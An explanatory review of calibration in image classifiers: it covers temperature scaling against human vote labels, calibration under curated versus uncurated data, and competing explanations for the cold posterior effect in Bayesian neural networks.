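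Another reply is that calibration against majority labels serves a different purpose. *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (2024) distinguishes uncertainty about whether a model is wrong from uncertainty about which label people would give. Someone who needs to know whether an answer will match the official label should calibrate against official labels, and for that purpose the model with 60% confidence is underconfident. Baan and colleagues are right that this does not measure how well a model represents disagreement, but their title goes too far if it means nobody should measure calibration against majority labels on such data.

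On CIFAR-10H, the choice of labels used to fit a model's temperature noticeably affects its calibration error. Tao and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 with 97.3% accuracy. When they fitted its temperature to majority labels, they got T = 2.03 and a calibration error of 4.29% against randomly drawn votes. Fitting it to vote shares gave T = 3.18 and an error of 1.51%. A single random vote per image worked almost as well, with an error of 1.53%, so this method need not require several votes per image.

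*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) agrees with Tao and colleagues' results on the same dataset better than it appears to. It uses the Brier score, the squared difference between predicted and human shares, summed over classes and averaged over images. Fitting the temperature to human votes lowered this score by only 0.002 to 0.003 for three ResNets, compared with an average of 0.079 for language models on ChaosNLI. That effect seems much smaller than the one Tao and colleagues found, but their ResNet-50's Brier score also fell by only 0.002, from 0.112 to 0.110. The new temperature corrected the average confidence but did little to distinguish the images on which people disagree.

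The 4.29% is also probably not all miscalibration. Some votes are careless mistakes, and a model that is rightly 99% confident would look almost five points overconfident against votes that are wrong 5% of the time. Calibrating to raw votes makes a model imitate both real disagreement and noise. Baan and colleagues acknowledge that separating the two is an important challenge.

### From curated to uncurated images

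Guo and colleagues assume that training, validation and test images come from the same distribution. Curation breaks this assumption if a product later receives the kinds of images that the labellers rejected. Suppose a model is right on 90 of 100 curated images with confidence 0.9. If the uncurated data adds 50 doubtful images with the same confidence, and the model is right on 30, its accuracy at that confidence falls to 120 out of 150, or 80%. The model is then overconfident by ten percentage points, but it would appear well calibrated on the curated images alone.

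Open-set images, which show none of the classes, also increase measured overconfidence because every answer to them is wrong. If they make up 10% of the data and the model gives them an average confidence of 60%, they add six percentage points of overconfidence, even if the model is perfectly calibrated on the rest.

Changes in the images can also improve measured calibration. Hekler and colleagues tested the models on ImageNet-V2, a set of newer photographs collected by a similar procedure. Calibration error rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points for older models but fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points for recent ones. The recent models had been underconfident, so when their accuracy dropped, it moved closer to their confidence. Wrong labels in ImageNet-V2 could produce part of this effect.

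Recalibration can also fail on distorted images. At the two strongest levels of distortion, temperature scaling raised the calibration error of EVA, one of the recent models, by 1.8 and 3.4 points. Calibration rankings can change between datasets too. On four biomedical datasets, Hekler and colleagues found that convolutional networks were consistently better calibrated than transformers in every generation of model they compared.

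A calibration result from a curated test set should hold on uncurated data if images given the same confidence are about equally likely to be classified correctly in both datasets. This is plausible when curation removed few images, or removed them for reasons unrelated to difficulty, such as being duplicates. It is unlikely when labellers rejected unclear pictures, as they did for CIFAR-10. The error rate of the curated labels must also be small compared with the calibration error the researcher wants to detect.

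The safest check is to carefully label a random sample of the uncurated images, including those that fit no class. With 1,000 images and accuracy near 90%, the sampling error in overall accuracy is about two percentage points either way. A sample of that size is enough to detect a large overall difference between confidence and accuracy, but checking each confidence bin as precisely would take about 1,000 images per bin.

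## How keeping only clear images affects Bayesian models

CIFAR-10's labellers rejected unclear pictures, which may help to explain a puzzling result about Bayesian neural networks. An ordinary network makes all its predictions with one setting of its parameters, the one on which training ends. Many other settings would fit the training images about as well but disagree about new ones. A Bayesian neural network averages the predictions of many settings and weights each by its posterior probability:

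posterior ∝ prior × likelihood

The prior describes how plausible a setting was before anyone looked at the labels. The likelihood is the probability that a network with this setting assigns to all the training labels together, normally the product of its probabilities for each label. If the prior and likelihood are both right, no other weighting of the settings should predict better on average.

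### Cold posteriors

In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) found a weighting that did predict better. They raised the posterior to the power 1/T. T is called a temperature, as in temperature scaling, but here it changes how much each parameter setting counts instead of adjusting the scores of one finished network. Suppose there are only two settings, with posterior probabilities of 60% and 40%. At T = 0.1, the ratio between them grows from 1.5 to 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, so the more probable setting gets 98% of the weight. Researchers call a posterior with T below 1 "cold".

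Wenzel and colleagues tested a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. At a temperature of T = 1, the Bayesian average predicted worse than a single network trained in the ordinary way. Its accuracy and cross-entropy improved markedly at temperatures below 0.1, and it still beat the single network at T = 0.0001. Lowering the temperature also improved its calibration error.

This is puzzling because T = 0.01 has the same effect on the likelihood as 100 copies of every training label. The copies contain no new information, so counting them should make the model overconfident. Wenzel and colleagues could only approximate the average by sampling parameter settings, but sampling errors did not seem to cause the effect. On artificial data that fitted the model's assumptions, T = 1 was best, as theory predicts. Making the prior wider or narrower did not remove the effect on CIFAR-10. They suspected another problem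 with the prior but did not establish this.

### When several labellers have to agree

*A Statistical Theory of Cold Posteriors in Deep Neural Networks* (Aitchison, 2020) argues that the likelihood is wrong because it ignores how people selected the images. In the paper's simplified model, S people label each image independently, and the image enters the dataset only if they all agree.

Suppose there are two classes and each of three labellers (S = 3) independently has a 90% chance of labelling an image correctly. All three are right with probability 0.9³ = 0.729 and all three are wrong with probability 0.1³ = 0.001. The dataset keeps only the images on which they agree, which is 73% of such images, and 0.729 / 0.730, or 99.9%, of the kept labels are right. The table repeats the calculation for clearer and less clear pictures of cats.

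| Chance that one labeller says "cat" | Images kept | Kept images labelled "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97.0% | over 99.99% |
| 90% | 73.0% | 99.9% |
| 70% | 37.0% | 92.7% |
| 50% | 25.0% | 50.0% |

If a parameter setting gives probability p to one labeller's answer, the probability that all S labellers give that answer is p^S, which makes each label stronger evidence. For example, if one setting gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.6, a single labeller's "cat" favours the first setting by a factor of 1.5, while agreement among three labellers favours it by 1.5³, or about 3.4. Raising the likelihood to the power S is the same as cooling it to T = 1/S. A cold posterior also sharpens the prior, but this only narrows the usual bell-shaped prior.

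The best temperature should only approximately equal 1/S, for two reasons. First, the rejected images also contain information, because an image that labellers disagree about probably lies near the boundary between two classes. A complete model would include the probability of disagreement, 1 − Σ p^S, for every rejected image, but researchers rarely have those images. Second, the test set has usually gone through the same selection. In the example, the model should therefore predict the agreed label with 99.9% confidence, but the standard method uses the single-labeller figure of 90%.

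Aitchison tried this on simulated data with Gaussian processes, Bayesian models that are easier to analyse than networks. When he trained and tested in the standard way on curated data, the best temperature fell roughly in proportion to 1/S. When he trained the same way but also scored the model on the rejected points, using the correct likelihood, the best temperature stayed near 1. So in the simulation, cooling helped because the test data was curated as well as the training data.

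### Galaxies, repeated votes and added noise

Aitchison's most direct test on real images used Galaxy Zoo 2, in which about 50 volunteers classified each galaxy. He simplified their answers to nine classes and built two datasets of 12,500 images each. One was a random sample, and the other contained the images on which volunteers agreed most, with the same balance of classes. He trained a ResNet-18 on 2,500 images from each dataset and tested it on the other 10,000. Cooling changed test error by a factor of about three on the curated images but by only about 20% on the random sample. This fits his theory but doesn't show that agreement among labellers matters in the specific way he describes, because the curated galaxies were also easier to classify. Any theory in which standard Bayesian networks overestimate label noise would predict a larger effect on those images.

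If curation causes the effect, cooling should become unnecessary once the model is trained on every labeller's answer. Aitchison could not get the answers for CIFAR-10's rejected pictures, so he used CIFAR-10H, which has roughly 50 votes for each CIFAR-10 test image. He trained on the test images and tested on the usual training set. Cooling helped a lot when he used one label per image and far less when he used all the votes.

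This result is weak evidence for curation. When all 50 voters agree, as they did on almost half of the images, using all their votes raises the likelihood to the power 50, as a temperature of 1/50 would. Aitchison acknowledges the similarity but argues that a Bayesian model should use all the available data. That is reasonable, but using all the votes would probably have given a similar result whatever had made the single-label likelihood too weak.

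Aitchison also replaced some of CIFAR-10's labels with noisy ones. As the noise increased, the benefit of cooling shrank, and eventually temperatures close to 1 worked better. He concludes that a poor prior is unlikely to be why cooling helps, because if it were, label noise should make little difference. This conclusion is too strong, because the noise would also matter if the prior's fault were that it implies too high a rate of wrong labels.

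### Turning off data augmentation

Noci and colleagues found stronger evidence against curation as the main cause. They trained Bayesian networks on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of street-level photographs of house numbers. T = 1 was close to optimal on both datasets when they trained without data augmentation, the common practice of randomly flipping or cropping training images. When they turned augmentation on, cooling helped again. The labels were equally curated with and without augmentation, so curation alone can't explain the difference.

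*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) reached the same conclusion with much more accurate sampling, calling the cold posterior effect "largely an artifact of data augmentation". The study used as much computation on CIFAR-10 as 60 million ordinary passes through the training data. At T = 1 and without augmentation, the Bayesian average was more accurate than both a single network and an average of 50 separately trained networks.

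*On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues, 2022) explains how augmentation could cause the effect. Suppose each image has four versions and each training step uses one at random. On average, the label counts as a quarter of a label for each version. If the network treats the versions as nearly the same picture, the quarters add up to one full label. If it treats them as unrelated pictures, each has only a quarter of a label as evidence, and a temperature of 1/4 would raise that to a full label.

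The best temperature should therefore fall as augmentation becomes more varied, and it did. On CIFAR-10, T = 1 worked best with simple flips, 0.01 to 0.1 with random crops, and 0.0001 or less with AugMix, which combines many kinds of distortion. The consensus model can't explain this range, because the labels were the same each time. It also doesn't easily explain how large the effect is. In one of Kapoor and colleagues' experiments, the best temperature was 0.001, which would correspond to about 1,000 labellers agreeing on every picture. Aitchison suggests only that this number, S, could be larger than 10.

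Noci and colleagues produced the effect through curation alone, but only with simulated labels. They trained a network on part of the data, drew S labels for each remaining image from its predicted probabilities, and kept the images on which all S labels agreed. Cooling helped only when they curated the test set as well as the training set, which agrees with Aitchison's simulation.

### Models that expect too much label noise

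Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, offer the more general explanation that standard Bayesian networks have priors that allow for more label noise than datasets like MNIST contain. Someone who hears that an MNIST digit is a 7 will be almost certain that a second labeller would also call it a 7, but these priors make the networks less certain. Adlam and colleagues calculated that, in a two-class Gaussian process, the probability that a second label for an image would differ from the first was 2% at T = 1 and about 0.4% at T = 0.01.

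Adlam and colleagues also show that a temperature below 1 can work best even when the posterior is calculated exactly. They generated 100 data points with a noise level of 0.1 and fitted a regression model that assumed various noise levels. The best temperature was 1 when the model assumed the correct level, below 1 when it assumed ten times too much noise, and above 1 when it assumed ten times too little. Curation is one reason a dataset may have less noise than the model assumes, but this explanation doesn't require any particular number of labellers to have agreed. Adlam and colleagues contrast MNIST and CIFAR-10 with commercial datasets whose labels come from user behaviour.

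Kapoor and colleagues put a number on how weak one label is. If a model starts out treating all possible class probabilities as equally likely, then after seeing one label for an image with C classes, its average confidence in that label is:

(1 + 1/T) / (C + 1/T)

With 100 classes and a temperature of T = 1, the model's confidence in an image's label is only 2%, even if it has trained on that image. At T = 0.01, it is 50.5%. Real networks also learn from similar images, so their confidence is usually different.

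If the problem is that the model assumes too much label noise, reducing the assumed noise should work as well as cooling. Kapoor and colleagues did this with a "noisy Dirichlet" model, which favours confident predictions on the training images, whatever the predicted class. It performed nearly as well at T = 1 as at any other temperature, even with data augmentation. Marek, Paige and Izmailov object in *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024) that the approximation used in those experiments also changes the likelihood. Their own version, which changes only the prior, still comes close to a cold posterior's performance.

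These results help explain how curation and augmentation can both matter. Augmentation weakens the evidence from each label. That does little harm if many labels are wrong, since the model should give them little weight anyway, but it is a serious mistake if nearly all of them are right. This would explain why removing augmentation or adding label noise each reduced the benefit of cooling in the experiments.

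### Priors and approximations

Noci and colleagues also produced the cold posterior effect without augmentation or extra curation, by training on random subsets of SVHN. Cooling helped more with 4,096 images than with 32,768. The consensus model predicts no change, because a random subset is as carefully curated as the whole dataset. Noci and colleagues attribute this to the prior, which has more influence when there are fewer images. Kapoor and colleagues reply that Bayesian neural networks have separate problems with very small datasets, though they agree that cold posteriors can have several causes.

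The method used to approximate the posterior can be another cause. One popular approximation ignores correlations between parameters. In *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) proved that in linear regression this approximation makes predictions too uncertain, on average, for inputs like those in the training data. Cooling can correct this even when the prior and the assumed noise level are both right, so overestimated label noise can't be the only reason cooling helps.

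*Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) compared seven approximation methods on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 without augmentation. Cooling greatly helped the two methods that use this shortcut, but made much less difference to methods that train several networks and push them apart. Replacing the usual prior with one of three alternatives changed little. All the methods used the same labels, so curation can't explain the differences between them.

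Cooling also helps where there are no curated labels. *Priors Matter* (2025) applied Bayesian networks to programs that learn simple video games from their scores, and lower temperatures went with better play. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) proves that whenever the effect occurs, the ordinary posterior underfits, meaning that a colder one would fit both the training and the test data better. Weak label evidence, a poor prior and a crude approximation can all cause underfitting, so the effect need not have a single cause.

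Aitchison's argument that agreement makes a label stronger evidence still holds, and he never claimed that curation was the only cause. But augmentation seems to explain most of what Wenzel and colleagues saw on CIFAR-10, and clean labels seem to make the effect of augmentation worse. Only simulations support the prediction that the best temperature is about 1/S.

### Using CIFAR-10's temperature on noisier data

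A temperature tuned on CIFAR-10 is likely to be too cold for datasets with noisier labels, because CIFAR-10's labels are unusually clean. The table uses Kapoor and colleagues' formula to give a rough estimate of the temperature at which a model's average confidence in a training label would equal the share of labels that are right. The last column shows the model's average confidence if it kept CIFAR-10's temperature.

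| Labels | Classes | Share wrong | Matching temperature | Confidence at T = 0.0006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, students | 10 | 0.54% | 0.0006 | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10N, one worker | 10 | 17.7% | 0.024 | 99.5% |
| Clothing1M, sellers' text | 14 | 38.5% | 0.051 | 99.2% |

With CIFAR-10's temperature, the model would be 99% confident in sellers' labels that are right only 61.5% of the time. The calculation treats every image separately and ignores augmentation, so these temperatures are not recommendations, but noisier labels probably do need less cooling. When Kapoor and colleagues added label noise to CIFAR-10 and to a small version of ImageNet, the best temperature changed with the amount of noise. For very noisy labels, Aitchison found that cooling eventually did harm, whereas Kapoor and colleagues could improve on the standard model at every noise level they tried, either by cooling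 it or by using the noisy Dirichlet model.

Cheng and colleagues recommend tuning the temperature on validation data before spending much effort on the prior. For a noisier application, the validation data should be a carefully labelled random sample of the new images, as it should be for checking calibration. A sample of only clear images would be misleading, because the benefit of cooling depended on curating the test data in both Aitchison's simulations and those of Noci and colleagues.

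If the new images also look different, it is hard to predict whether the temperature should go up or down. The 2021 sampling study found that cooling made Bayesian networks much more robust to noise in the test images, whereas Odgers and colleagues found that a temperature above 1 worked better on inputs unlike the training data. Aitchison adds that a model that needs a very low temperature may have a faulty prior or approximation, and that fixing this matters more for reliable uncertainty estimates than finding the best temperature.
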